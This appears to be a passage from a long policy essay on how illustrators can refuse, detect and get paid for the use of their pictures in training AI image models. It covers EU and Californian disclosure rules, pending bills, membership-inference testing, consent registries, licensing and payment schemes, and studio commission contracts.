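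Supporters can add that a default is easy to change. Shoptet altered thousands of shops within about a month, and ArtStation's new owners reversed a policy of almost four years in one announcement. But wrongly refusing training on an artist's behalf is easier to correct than wrongly failing to refuse it. If she would have agreed, she can switch the tag off and a developer can use her pictures next time. If she would have refused, her pictures may be in a model before she finds the setting, and they will stay there.

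## Disclosure: how an artist can learn that a work was used

An artist who refused too late, or who suspects that a crawler ignored her refusal, needs to know which of her pictures a developer has already taken. Without that knowledge, she has little basis for a complaint and little chance in court. Szpunar advised the EU judges not to answer the questions about training in the Like Company case, partly because he saw no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on the company's articles.

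Disclosure, as a legal duty, means that developers must tell outsiders what they trained on. It doesn't require them to ask or pay anyone.

### The EU's summary of training content

The AI Act requires every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training. The duty began on 2 August 2025, but companies have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on the market when it began. The European Commission has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

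The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains a form that companies have to fill in. For pictures, a company ticks one of three size ranges, the largest being more than a billion images. It names and links to every large public dataset (one that makes up over 3% of the public data of its kind). If it crawled the web itself, it lists its crawlers, the collection period and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content taken. Small companies can list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. Companies also answer questions about users' data and how they handled opt-outs.

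Companies can be much vaguer about data they obtained privately. For licensed data, they need to state only that licences exist and what kinds of data are covered, because the owners who signed the licences already know about them. They have to name other private datasets only if the names are already public.

The form doesn't require a list of works, because the Commission reasoned that the law calls only for a summary. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules, will not check whether a company used a particular picture.

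If a developer that used LAION's list fills in the form conscientiously, our illustrator will find the list's name and a link, and can search it for her swamp dragon. If the developer crawled the web itself, she may find artstation.com among the domains. She would then learn that the company took pictures from ArtStation, but not whether it took hers. Her portfolio is harder to trace. The developer has to list only the main part of each address, so a portfolio hosted on another company's domain would appear only under that company's name. If she has her own domain, 200 pictures may be too few to put it in the top 10%, so its absence wouldn't show that her work went unused.

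The Commission recommends that companies tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped a site that isn't on the list. That would tell an artist almost what she needs to know, but companies are free to ignore the recommendation.

The duty also does not cover most fine-tuning. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally counts as a provider only if the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The student who fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on Hollie Mengert's illustrations in two and a half hours would not have to provide a summary.

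### What companies publish

Midjourney's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) is a completed form that discloses little. The company ticked the box for more than a billion images but named none in the space for large public datasets. Instead of naming its crawlers, it wrote that deals were confidential, so an artist can't block the crawlers by name. It gave the domains as ".com, .org, and .net as well as other global sites".

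Midjourney trains on text and images from its users' interactions with the model. If someone buys an illustrator's art pack and uploads a picture of a monster from it to get variations, that image may enter the training data. Robots.txt files don't cover such uploads.

The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin collects and grades these summaries. Its running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, includes 80 summaries and 46 models that seem to need one but lack it. Midjourney received a D for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. OpenAI's GPT Images 2.0 received a C+ and a D+, and Black Forest Labs' FLUX.3 received a B and a C. Bria AI received the best grades for an image model, a B+ and an A+.

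The grades depend on the lab's own scoring method, but they partly reflect information that companies left out. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reviews the 39 summaries the lab had found by early August. None lists the specific websites the company crawled. Most of those that name Common Crawl don't specify which snapshot the company used, so nobody can check whether that snapshot included a given page.

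The rules allow other gaps. Microsoft's *MAI Image 2.6 Data Summary* cites confidentiality terms for its private image datasets, which the form permits. Open Future, which had drafted its own, stricter template, complains in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the Commission replaced precise figures with broad ranges.

The AI Office has only begun enforcement. It sent companies its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 and has launched a complaint tool, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Any person or company may file a complaint, so an illustrator could report that Midjourney listed no websites, though even a complete list of the top 10% of websites might not include hers.

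### California's AB 2013

California's training-data transparency law, AB 2013 (*Civil Code section 3111*), has applied since 1 January 2026. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets covering twelve points, including the sources or owners of the data, its approximate size, whether any of it is under copyright, whether they bought or licensed it, and when they collected it. The law does not require developers to list domains or name crawlers.

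It reaches further than the EU rule, however, covering systems released since the start of 2022, including free ones. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, in the newsletter Popular AI (2026), points out that there is no minimum company size, that individuals can count as developers, and that fine-tuning can trigger the duty if it materially changes how a system performs. On that reading, anyone who offers Californians a model fine-tuned on Mengert's work has to state where the pictures came from. For a set of 32 illustrations by one person, naming the "sources or owners" gives an artist all the detail needed. The state would probably never pursue a hobbyist abroad, but Mengert could still cite the law.

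The same words produce almost no disclosure for a base model. Midjourney's *AB2013 Documentation* (2026) describes its sources as public web content, data from third parties and users, and data the company generated itself. It says collection started in 2022, puts the scale at "billions", and adds that some of the material may be under copyright and "is used under fair use". Popular AI concludes that an illustrator trying to find out whether xAI's chatbot Grok trained on one of her drawings might get a dataset and a range of dates to check, but no searchable list of works.

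AB 2013 has no penalties of its own, so California would have to enforce it through its general law against unfair competition. xAI has sued to have AB 2013 struck down, but in March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend it while the case continues. An appeals court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November, so developers still have to comply.

### Bills that would go down to single works

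A federal bill, the U.S. Senate's *Copyright Labeling and Ethical AI Reporting Act* (CLEAR Act, 2026), would require much finer detail. Anyone who trains or releases a generative model would have to send the Copyright Office a notice with a summary of "each copyrighted work" in the training data. The notice would be due 30 days before the model's release or commercial use, and older models would need one too. The Office would put all notices in a public database.

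But the bill defines a copyrighted work as a registered one. If our illustrator has never registered her 200 pictures, a company could train on all of them and leave them out of its notice. Even registered pictures would be difficult to report, because the Copyright Office's online catalogue describes works in words without showing them. A developer holding a picture of a dragon can't easily tell which registration, if any, covers it.

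An owner whose work was missing could sue. The court could impose a penalty of at least $5,000 for each missing notice, up to $2.5 million a year, and the money would go to the Copyright Office. The owner could recover legal fees and have the court stop the use until the company filed its notice, which would disclose the use but not compensate her for it. The American Society for Collective Rights Licensing, which represents photographers and illustrators, backs the bill, according to Senator Schiff's office (2026).

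Senators Adam Schiff and John Curtis introduced the CLEAR Act on 10 February 2026. AIP's *Copyright Labeling and Ethical AI Reporting (CLEAR) Act of 2026* (2026) lists no action since. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

Another approach is to make companies answer when a copyright owner asks. The federal TRAIN Act, which Senator Peter Welch reintroduced in July 2025, would let owners subpoena a developer's training records without suing first if they believe in good faith that the developer used their work. California's AB 412 would also require developers to answer owners' requests. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *California's New AI Bill to Require Copyright Disclosure of Training Data*, written when the bill was new, describes damages of at least $1,000 for each day that a developer failed to answer after the deadline.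 The bill stalled in 2025, and lawmakers were considering it again in June 2026.

### Searching a dataset and testing a model

If the training data is public, the illustrator can check it without anyone's cooperation. She can search LAION's list for the web address or caption of her dragon picture. She can also use CLIP, the model LAION used to filter its pictures, to turn the dragon picture into a set of numbers and look for entries with similar numbers. This second search also finds copies on other people's sites.

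A match shows that the picture was at that address when Common Crawl saved the page and that LAION listed it, but not that a particular company trained on it, because developers use only part of the list. Finding no match is also weak evidence that a company didn't use the work, since it may have other sources. LAION withdrew the original list in December 2023, after Stanford researchers found links to child abuse images in it, and released a cleaned version in August 2024. A search today may therefore not cover exactly what early versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on.

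Most commercial developers don't publish their datasets, so an artist has to test the model itself. The crudest test is to enter the work's caption as a prompt and see whether the model reproduces the work. A near-copy would be strong evidence of training, because a model is very unlikely to arrive at the same composition and brushstrokes by accident. But *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* found that near-copies are rare even among the pictures repeated most often in the training data, so the model will almost certainly not reproduce the work even if the developer did train on it.

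Membership inference tests whether a picture was in a model's training data. The tester repeats a training step on the artist's picture without adjusting the model's weights, then compares the model's error with its errors on pictures it can't have seen. Models tend to make slightly smaller errors on pictures they were trained on. The test works only if the tester can measure the model's error, as with Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download. Midjourney's customers can't run it because they receive only finished pictures.

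For a very large model the difference is small. Suppose a test flags 2% of pictures that were in the training data and 1% of those that weren't. If the illustrator starts out thinking it equally likely that the dragon was or wasn't used, a flag raises the probability that it was to only two thirds. Testing all 200 pictures in her portfolio would still give weak evidence. She should expect four flags if the company used them all and two if it used none, but even if it used none, she would get four or more about one time in seven. A test that flagged 20% of used pictures, and still only 1% of the others, would settle the question, because she could then expect about 40 flags instead of four if the company used them all.

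To measure the rate of false alarms, she also needs similar pictures that certainly weren't in the training data. She can use pictures made after the model's release, but they may differ from hers in other ways that affect the error. For future work, she can avoid this problem by having software choose one of 1,000 faint patterns at random and add it to her pictures before she posts them. A later model that wasn't trained on those pictures would have only a one in 1,000 chance of scoring that pattern better than the other 999. But a faint pattern in 200 pictures may have no measurable effect on a model trained on billions.

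Fine-tuned models are much easier to test because each picture in a small training set has much more influence. If the studio fine-tuned a model on the illustrator's cover and sketches and then shared the model, she would have a fair chance of showing that her work was used. For a closed base model, the only reliable way to find out is a lawsuit that gets far enough for the court to order the developer to produce its records.

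### Steam's AI disclosure

Game studios that sell through Steam, the largest store for PC games, must publicly disclose some uses of AI. Valve, which runs Steam, introduced the requirement in January 2024 and rewrote the form in January 2026. Under the 2026 wording, developers must declare AI-generated content that ships with the game and reaches players, including art, sound, story and translation, as well as AI-generated material on the store page and in marketing. They don't have to declare AI tools that only make their work more efficient, such as coding assistants. If the game generates content while people play, they must also describe the safeguards against illegal content. Valve shows the developer's description of its AI use on the game's store page.

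A studio that uses generated art on its loading screens therefore has to disclose this in its own words. It doesn't have to name the image model, and it usually doesn't know whose pictures the model was trained on. Rough generated sketches that a painter uses for reference and that players never see seem to fall outside the rule, although the model that made them was trained on the same artists' work.

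Valve wants to inform players, who care what is in a game when deciding whether to buy it, and some of whom avoid generated art. The illustrator wants to know what the tool was trained on. If studios had to name the tool, she could look up its EU summary. That would be useful for a model with a well-documented dataset, but in Midjourney's summary she would find nothing more specific than ".com".

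### Trade secrets, costs and long lists

xAI told the court that AB 2013 would "eviscerate" trade secret protections, as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) reports. On appeal it added that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect. California replied that it wants only high-level descriptions, and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish. Judge Bernal was also unconvinced. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his remark that xAI had resorted to "generalizations and hypotheticals". The Knight Institute, which campaigns for free speech, supports the state in Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), arguing that users need this information to make informed decisions.

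The objection is plausible against a full list of sources, since choosing good data is part of what makes a model good, but it is much weaker against telling one artist about one picture. The illustrator could submit the dragon picture, and the company could compare its fingerprint with those of its training pictures and answer yes or no. A rival doing the same would learn only about pictures it already had, and the company could limit the service to people who show that they own the work. The company would have to keep a fingerprint of every picture it trained on, but a fingerprint is not a copy, so the EU's limit on storing copies shouldn't prevent this.

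The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects to the bill as a threat to small developers (Mullin 2025, *California A.B. 412 Stalls Out*). Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) argues that it demands "information that often does not exist". This is largely true for pictures, because LAION's records have no field for the artist and a developer can't work out who owns a billion images. But an artist who asks about her own picture supplies that information herself.

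As for cost, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press, argues that well-funded companies can do what smaller ones have done. The lab in Dublin gave its highest grades to Pleias, a small French company, and to Switzerland's public Apertus model. But the developers of both had openness in mind from the start, so their summaries are poor evidence of what it would cost a start-up that kept no records. The EU reduces the burden a little by letting small companies submit a shorter list of domains, and anyone who modifies a model reports only the data they added.

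The last objection is that a complete list would be too long to use, but people search long lists instead of reading them. So far, artists have had trouble with lists that are too short. The settlement between Anthropic and the writers came with a searchable list of some 480,000 books. Books are easier to look up than pictures because they have titles and registration numbers, but large image lists can be searched too. LAION's list would take about 185 years to read at one second an entry, and it has a picture search that covers billions of images.

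## Asking first: opt-in datasets, licences and payment

Under an opt-in rule, a developer may use a work only if its owner has agreed. Silence counts as a refusal, so the rule protects even an illustrator who has never heard of robots.txt. The developer has to find owners and ask them, whereas opt-outs and disclosure duties leave artists to find out what a developer is doing. An owner who agrees usually grants a licence, which can also set a price.

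### Why one yes is too coarse

Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* that a box marked "allow AI training" would be a poor way to ask for consent, even though it would satisfy an opt-in rule. Artists who tick it agree to whatever people later do with the model, for as long as the model exists. The developer may also train a second model on the first model's images, and by then nobody can trace the artists whose work made it possible. Leaving the box empty also rules out uses the artist would have welcomed.

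Our illustrator might let a base model train on her 200 pictures but not want strangers to generate pictures in her style. She might let a student use the swamp dragon in a free game but refuse it to a gambling app. Creative Commons licences already let people make one such distinction, by allowing only non-commercial use. A consent scheme could give her more control than copyright, which doesn't cover her style. It would also need rules for works with several owners, such as her fan art.

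Existing labels can express few licence terms. Balan and colleagues point out that the IPTC field can record a refusal but not an agreement, while C2PA can hold separate answers for training and for prompts. For finer conditions they recommend ODRL, a language for writing licence terms that software can read. An owner could use it to set an expiry date or change the terms later.

### Checking permission when someone generates a picture

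Hutiri and colleagues, who work at Sony AI, want developers to ask permission before training, but they also propose a check each time somebody uses the model. Software would break the user's request into descriptors, which specify what the picture should show, transformations, which specify how to change it, and qualifiers, which cover details such as resolution and where and why the user will publish the result. References to a particular artist or work would need permission, but generic terms like "anime" would not.

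Suppose the illustrator has made two entries in a consent registry, a database of what each owner allows. One allows people to alter her swamp dragon for non-commercial projects until the end of 2027, and the other forbids anyone to use her style. A studio uploads its own photo of a castle and asks for a painting of it in her style, for its Steam page.

1. A program called the user intent agent picks out the photo, the style and the intended use.
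2. A second program, the opt-in agent, recognises that the style belongs to a particular artist and looks her up in the registry.
3. The registry returns her conditions. If she had no entry, that would count as a refusal.
4. The opt-in agent compares the request with her conditions and turns it down.
5. The user intent agent tells the studio why, and helps it to rephrase the request into one that would pass.

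A student's request for a picture of the dragon at night, for a free game, meets the illustrator's conditions. The system then generates the picture, records that it did so, credits the illustrator and makes her eligible for payment. Hutiri and colleagues' own example comes from music and uses terms that the singer Grimes set for a pilot scheme. Users may add Grimes's voice to their own recordings and lyrics, but a request to hear her sing "Rolling in the Deep" fails, because the terms don't allow anyone to combine her voice with another person's song.

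Developers cannot remove a single picture from a trained model, but this design lets artists change their minds by editing a registry entry so that the next request fails.

The system works only where a company runs the model and sees every request. The student who fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on Hollie Mengert's illustrations published a model that others could run on their own computers, without their requests passing through a registry. Users can also describe a style in generic words instead of naming the artist. Because the system treats a user's own uploads as approved, it would need fingerprinting or something similar to detect that an upload is one of Matty Burnham's watercolours.

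Hutiri and colleagues themselves raise further problems. Nobody has established how accurately software could make these checks, or decided who should own the registry. Users ask for artists they know, so famous artists would earn most of the money. Our illustrator would gain control over her style but probably earn very little.

### Firefly and the older terms of a stock library

Adobe's Firefly is the best-known image model built on licensed pictures. Adobe says it trained the first commercial version on Adobe Stock, openly licensed content and works whose copyright had expired. Photographers and illustrators, whom Adobe calls contributors, sell licences to their pictures through the Adobe Stock library. Bloomberg Government's *Adobe’s ‘Ethical’ AI Firefly Used Rivals’ AI Images for Training* (2024) puts the library's size at hundreds of millions of images.

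Adobe says the terms that contributors had already accepted allow it to create and train Firefly, and it offers no opt-out for Adobe Stock content. Contributors who signed up before image models existed agreed to sell pictures to designers and publishers, and could hardly have foreseen this use. Those who upload pictures today can know about Firefly, but can refuse only by selling elsewhere. If Adobe reads its terms correctly, it has legal permission to use these pictures, but for many of them it doesn't have consent in the sense that the protesters of 2022 meant.

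Adobe pays eligible contributors a yearly bonus and made the fourth payment on 17 September 2026. The amount depends on how many of a contributor's pictures and videos Adobe considered for training in the twelve months to 2 June, and on how many licences for them were sold in that period. Adobe pays at its own discretion and gives no formula, though Adobe (2023) said that the first bonus gave more weight to licences than to the number of pictures. Adobe (2024) described the bonus as an addition to "regular stock licensing revenue which covers Firefly training". Counting that revenue as payment for training is odd, since contributors earn it when a customer licenses a picture and would have earned it even if Adobe had never trained a model.

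The payments seem to be small. For the 2025 round, the largest RedShark News could find in users' forums was about $400 for 10,000 photos, or four cents a photo. At that rate, our illustrator's 200 pictures would earn $8. Adobe normally pays out only once a contributor's balance reaches $25, but it has lowered the minimum to $1 for three months for people who received the 2026 bonus. This suggests that many of them got less than $25. Adobe also runs Missions, in which it pays selected contributors extra for kinds of picture it is short of. Missions come much closer to opt-in, because contributors who aren't interested can ignore the offer.

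In April 2024 Bloomberg reported that Adobe had trained Firefly partly on AI-generated pictures, including some made with rival tools such as Midjourney, and had never made this clear while presenting Firefly as the safer product. People had uploaded these pictures to Adobe Stock like any others. The Decoder says they made up 5% of the training data taken from Adobe Stock. Creative Bloq quotes a post claiming that many still carried the names of artists from the original prompts, including plaintiffs in *Andersen v. Stability AI*.

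In the Berkman Klein Center's *Adobe's 'Ethical' Firefly AI Was Trained on Midjourney Images* (2024), the Harvard law professor Rebecca Tushnet says that this probably doesn't make Firefly less safe for its customers, but that it undermines the idea that Firefly is unique. For artists the second point matters more. If Midjourney trained on our illustrator's portfolio and a Midjourney user sold the results through Adobe Stock, her work has indirectly helped to train Firefly without a licence from her. This affects only a small part of the training data, but Adobe hasn't stopped doing it. AI-generated items count towards the 2026 bonus, so Adobe pays the person who typed the prompt but not the artists whose work the image generator was trained on.

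Bria, whose image model earned the best grades of any for disclosure, licenses its training pictures from suppliers, mostly stock libraries and archives such as Getty Images. It shares revenue with them based on software estimates of how much each supplier's pictures influenced a generated image. This is closer to paying for use than Adobe's bonus is. But the library signs the licence, so an artist whose work it holds gets whatever her contract with the library provides.

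### How the rule for sharing changes the payment

Suppose a developer puts $10 million into a pool for the 10 million pictures it trained on. If every picture earns the same, each earns $1, and the illustrator receives $200 for her 200 pictures. Other ways of dividing the pool could give her very different amounts. Assume that the pictures come from 20,000 contributors and that customers bought 20 million licences to them that year, including 40 for her monsters.

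| Rule | Calculation | Her payment |
|---|---|---|
| Equal amount per picture | 200 × $1 | $200 |
| Half per picture, half per licence sold | 200 × $0.50 + 40 × $0.25 | $110 |
| Everything per licence sold | 40 × $0.50 | $20 |
| Equal amount per contributor | $10 million ÷ 20,000 | $500 |

She does badly when sales count towards payment because the average picture in the pool sold two licences, while hers sold one for every five pictures. A photographer of office meetings might do well. Sales are a questionable measure in any case, since the pictures designers buy for brochures have no obvious connection with those a model learns most from.

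Each rule can also be gamed in a different way. At $1 a picture, someone who uploads 100,000 AI-generated monsters collects up to $100,000, unless the library excludes AI images from the pool. Paying every contributor the same amount encourages people to open several accounts. Influence, which Bria uses to set payments, is hard to measure, although paying by it sounds fairest. Balan and colleagues warn that several existing methods measure only how much an output resembles a training picture, which doesn't prove that the picture caused it. Methods that do test for causes can't yet handle billions of pictures, and any one picture has almost no effect on a very large model.

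The size of the collection matters more than any of these rules. If the same $10 million had to cover the 2.3 billion pictures in LAION's English-language list, each would earn less than half a cent, and the illustrator would get 87 cents for all 200. Paying $1 a picture would cost the developer $2.3 billion. Licensing can therefore provide a noticeable income from a small, selected collection but almost nothing from a copy of the whole web.

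Balan and colleagues also list rewards other than money, such as free AI tools, discounts or a higher place in search results. Higher placement is a doubtful reward, because a portfolio site that ranks consenting artists above the others penalises those who refuse. The Norwegian publishers wanted Meta to rule out this penalty.

### Collective licensing

No developer will negotiate with an illustrator over a payment of 87 cents. Collective licensing lets one body license the works of many creators and divide the money among them. This has long worked for other uses of pictures. In Britain the artists' organisation DACS runs a scheme called Payback, which gives visual artists a share of the fees that schools, businesses and others pay to copy pages from books and magazines. The individual sums are too small to justify a contract between a school and an illustrator. Artists apply each year and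 report where their pictures have appeared.

A collective licence for training could be opt-in if the body licensed only the work of artists who had joined and agreed to that use. In November 2024 Spain's culture ministry proposed a looser scheme, extended collective licensing, which would have let collecting societies license works, including pictures, by artists who had never joined. Those artists would have been paid, but they would have had to opt out to refuse. Creators objected, and the ministry dropped the draft in January 2025. SpicyIP's *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments* (2026) mentions an informal Spanish survey in which authors preferred that AI developers not license their work at all, even for compensation. The survey probably attracted the angriest authors, but its result fits the interviews with artists.

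### India's proposal for a compulsory licence

Under statutory remuneration, the law lets people use a work without permission but requires them to pay for it. India has the most developed proposal of this kind for AI training, published on 8 December 2025 by a committee under the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade. According to LiveLaw's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works* (2025), developers could train "as a matter of right" on any copyrighted work they had lawful access to, and would owe royalties to the owners.

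The committee rejected an EU-style opt-out because small creators often don't know about it, lack bargaining power and can't detect scraping. The evidence on artists and robots.txt supports this. An opt-in rule would also protect people who don't know their rights, but the committee thought that negotiating separately with so many owners would be costly and unworkable. Its plan would pay small creators but, as BananaIP's *Use of copyright works for AI in India* confirms, owners would have no right to withhold their works from training.

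The money would go through a new non-profit body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training. A government-appointed committee would set the royalty as a percentage of a developer's global revenue, and courts could review the rate. A hypothetical rate of 1% would yield our $10 million pool from a company with $1 billion in revenue. Developers already earning money from models trained on protected work would owe royalties for those models too.

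The collective would first split the pool among classes of work, such as music and pictures, using the developers' summaries of their training data. Copyright societies and similar bodies would then pay the individual owners. Owners who don't belong to one could also claim if they registered their works. An illustrator who never registers her 200 pictures would have no veto and receive no payment. The summaries would describe only the categories, sources and nature of the data, so a society would have no record of whose pictures a developer had used most. It would have to adopt a rule like those in the table.

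Developers would still not be allowed to bypass a paywall, so SpicyIP argues that a paywall would be the only way to resist automatic scraping. A paywall wouldn't suit a portfolio that art directors need to find. Our illustrator's art pack already has a price, but a developer who bought one copy would need no further permission to train on it.

The industry is split over the plan, which India's IT ministry supported. Nasscom, which represents technology companies, dissented and asked for an exception with a machine-readable opt-out, much like the EU's. The department extended the consultation to 6 February 2026, according to CADE's *India extends consultation deadline on generative AI and copyright policy*. Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (4 October 2026) reported that the committee had gone quiet and hadn't yet prepared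 its second paper, due by February, on questions such as who owns AI outputs and who is liable for them.

Thyagarajan reports in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* that on 24 July 2026 the Delhi High Court refused the news agency ANI an interim order against OpenAI. Justice Amit Bansal provisionally found that, on the facts of ANI's case, the training was fair dealing. Parliament could still create a paid licence, but the finding weakens the political case for one, since developers will ask why they should pay for something the law may already allow for free.

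### Is there enough licensed data?

Bansal also thought it would be "economically unviable" to develop a language model if training required licences from multiple sources. Developers of image models make the same argument about licensing images, and usually add that a model trained only on licensed work would be worse. Both claims have some support.

In *Time to ACCCT*, a British report based on a workshop with 24 companies and organisations, Bennett, Collomosse and colleagues accept that developers can't license crawled pictures one by one. They want software to handle much of the licensing, but say that some of the necessary technology isn't ready. Adobe's Missions show that even a library of hundreds of millions of pictures has gaps. Stock libraries have many pictures of smiling office workers and probably far fewer ink drawings of swamp monsters, so a game studio might notice these gaps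 sooner than an advertising agency. Hutiri and colleagues acknowledge that refusals could also make the remaining data less varied.

Adobe's Firefly shows that a commercial image model can be built mostly on licensed and public-domain pictures. However, 5% of its training images were AI-generated, which makes it a less clean test than Adobe's advertising suggested. CommonCanvas, an academic model from 2023, is a better-controlled test. Its developers trained it on about 70 million Creative Commons pictures, roughly 3% of the number in LAION's English-language list, and people who compared its output with Stable Diffusion 2's rated the two about equally good. Many of the pictures had no usable captions, so the developers had another AI model write them.

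That result considerably weakens the claim that developers need billions of pictures. But Stable Diffusion 2 dates from 2022, so matching it is little evidence that licensed data could produce a model as good as the best in 2026. The model that wrote the captions had also learned partly from pictures scraped from the web. The photographers had chosen an open licence, but many did so years before anyone trained image models, so they are in a similar position to Adobe's early contributors. A collection in which every artist had knowingly agreed to training would be smaller still.

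When a developer could pay for the missing images, "too scarce" often means they are too expensive. If our illustrator's kind of dragon is rare in the libraries, a developer could commission 200 from her, and she would have a good argument for charging far more than $1 each. Fine-tuning needs even fewer images, so a studio that wants a particular look could agree terms with one artist in an afternoon, although the base model might still have been trained on unlicensed work.

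### Large libraries and single artists

Licensing could mainly benefit those who already own many pictures. A developer that needs 50 million images saves a lot of work by signing one contract with a library, and the library can bargain. If a library holds 6 million of the 10 million pictures in our pool, it receives $6 million, but its contributors get only what their contracts promise. Adobe is in an even stronger position because it owns both the library and the model, so it decides what to pay its suppliers. A strict licensing rule would also help such a company compete, since a start-up without a library would have to buy the rights that Adobe already has.

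This is a reason to be careful about the terms, but it is a weak reason to do without licences, because the illustrator gets nothing if the training is fair use or if the illustrator has a right to opt out and doesn't use it. A collective can narrow the gap by paying each member a minimum sum before it shares out the rest by volume. Paying each of the 20,000 contributors $100 first would use $2 million, and the remaining $8 million would pay 80 cents a picture. Our illustrator would get $260, while a contributor with 100,000 pictures would get $80,100 instead of $100,000.

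Bennett and colleagues suggest a bank of optional template agreements, so that an artist without a lawyer could start from fair terms, and a quality mark for developers who meet agreed standards on payment and transparency. The government could start by requiring the mark of developers who want public contracts. They also propose a public register where owners could list work they are willing to license. An artist who listed 200 pictures of dragons would be easier to find, but she would still be one seller among thousands, and a developer who could copy similar pictures from the web for free would have little reason to use the register. The plan therefore depends on courts or legislators making unlicensed copying risky, which Britain's existing law does only for copies made in Britain.

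## Contracts between a studio and the artists it hires

A studio that commissions a picture already has the file it would need for training, and in many cases it also owns the copyright. Most commission contracts don't mention training, so the ordinary ownership clauses determine whether the studio may train on the picture, even though neither side has discussed it.

### Who owns a commissioned picture

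If the studio owns the copyright in our illustrator's cover, it needs no further permission to fine-tune a model on the cover. She can assign the copyright to the studio, or their contract can make the cover a "work made for hire", in which case US law treats the studio as the author from the start.

An American employer automatically counts as the legal author of whatever its staff draw as part of the job. A studio gets this status for a freelancer's work only if the work belongs to one of nine categories and a written agreement calls it a work made for hire, according to the U.S. Copyright Office. The relevant category, in a list published by the law firm Vondran Legal, is "a part of a motion picture or other audiovisual work", because American courts treat video games as audiovisual works. A monster that appears in the game fits this category, but the cover may not, because it isn't part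 of the game itself. The illustrator could therefore own the cover even after signing a contract that calls it a work made for hire. Studios' lawyers often add a clause that assigns the copyright to the studio in case the work doesn't qualify.

For training, it makes almost no difference whether the studio has the artist assign the copyright or commissions a work made for hire, because few image models will still be in use by the time an artist could reclaim the rights. *Understanding Your Contract*, a guide from the freelance photographers' group Your Visual Colleagues, notes that US law lets artists reclaim an assigned copyright after 35 years but not a work made for hire.

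If the illustrator only licenses the cover, for example to sell and promote the game, she keeps the copyright and the license doesn't cover training. The studio is then in the same position as any other developer. In the United States it could argue fair use. In the EU, unless she has refused, it could rely on the text and data mining exception, because a client who holds the file has lawful access to it. The Scottish Society of Playwrights' *Quick Guide* gives writers a sentence to put on a script's title page to reserve the work from the exception. An illustrator could put a similar sentence in her contract, where it would count for more than a line in robots.txt. The EU directive overrides contract terms that conflict with its research exception, but not terms that conflict with the general exception on which companies rely. A studio that has promised not to train therefore can't rely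 on the general exception.

Your Visual Colleagues also warn photographers that the absence of an AI clause "is not neutral". This is true of assignments but overstated for narrow licences, though many licences are broader than they look. *For the Avoidance of Doubt*, an article by the law firm AGG on the Authors Guild's advice to writers, lists phrases that can permit training without mentioning AI: "internal purposes", "research" and "data mining". An unlimited right to sublicense has the same effect, because the client can pass the pictures to an AI company.

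The Wall Street Journal's new agreement for freelance photographers gives the paper ownership of their work and the right to sublicense it. A Photo Editor (2025) published a letter in which photographers object to both clauses and say a $600 rate is too little in return. Fstoppers' *650 Freelance Photographers Are Fighting the WSJ Over an AI Contract* notes that the sublicensing clause makes no exception for AI companies, and that the Journal's owner, News Corp, signed a deal with OpenAI in 2024 that could be worth $250 million. According to a reporter quoted by Talking Biz News, the Journal said the changes were essential to protect its online archive. Your Visual Colleagues reply that the New York Times protects its archive equally well while sharing the copyright with its photographers.

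A game studio has a better reason to want ownership, because sole ownership makes it simpler to do things it may later need to do, such as put a monster in an expansion, print it on a T-shirt or sue someone who copies it. But the contract that assigns the copyright can also include a promise by the studio not to train image models on the monster.

### Delivering an asset and delivering a skill

Jon Lam, a senior storyboard artist at Riot Games, thinks contracts should let studios use an artist's picture for reference but not for fine-tuning. In Variety VIP+'s *Why Studios Training AI on Artist Work Has Risks*, he distinguishes delivering an asset from delivering "a digital version of your skills". When a studio buys 30 monsters from our illustrator and later needs 50 more, it has to come back to her or pay someone else to paint them. If it has fine-tuned a model on the first 30, it may not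 have to pay anyone. Her price for those 30 assumed that a studio wanting more would need a painter.

A studio could reply that it has always bought concept art for other people to follow. A team of 40 may build a whole game in a look that one painter established, and the studio doesn't pay the painter for each barrel and tree. Lam accepts this, since he would allow reference use. But the studio paid the people on that team wages to follow the concept art, and a model could do that work in their place.

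How much of an artist's skill a studio's model can learn depends on how much art the studio has. With one cover and a few sketches, a model would probably learn to repeat the cover. Studio Atelico needed more art for its phone game *Bobium Brawlers*, which generates portraits of creatures from descriptions that players type. In 80 Level's *New Indie Game Uses Local AI Model*, the studio's chief executive, Piero Molino, says the studio first trained its image model on about 20 creatures drawn by the artist José Luna. The model then made every dragon purple, because the only dragon in the set was purple. It also left the eyes off some creatures that players had described as objects. Luna drew more creatures to supply the missing examples, the studio retrained the model, and the set has grown to about 100.

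Luna drew those later creatures mainly to teach the model, which is a different job from illustrating a game. A price per picture may not suit that work. So far, Luna's case also counts against the simplest fear about fine-tuning, that it will leave the artist with less work, because the model's mistakes led to about 80 more drawings.

### What Studio Atelico's draft contract offers

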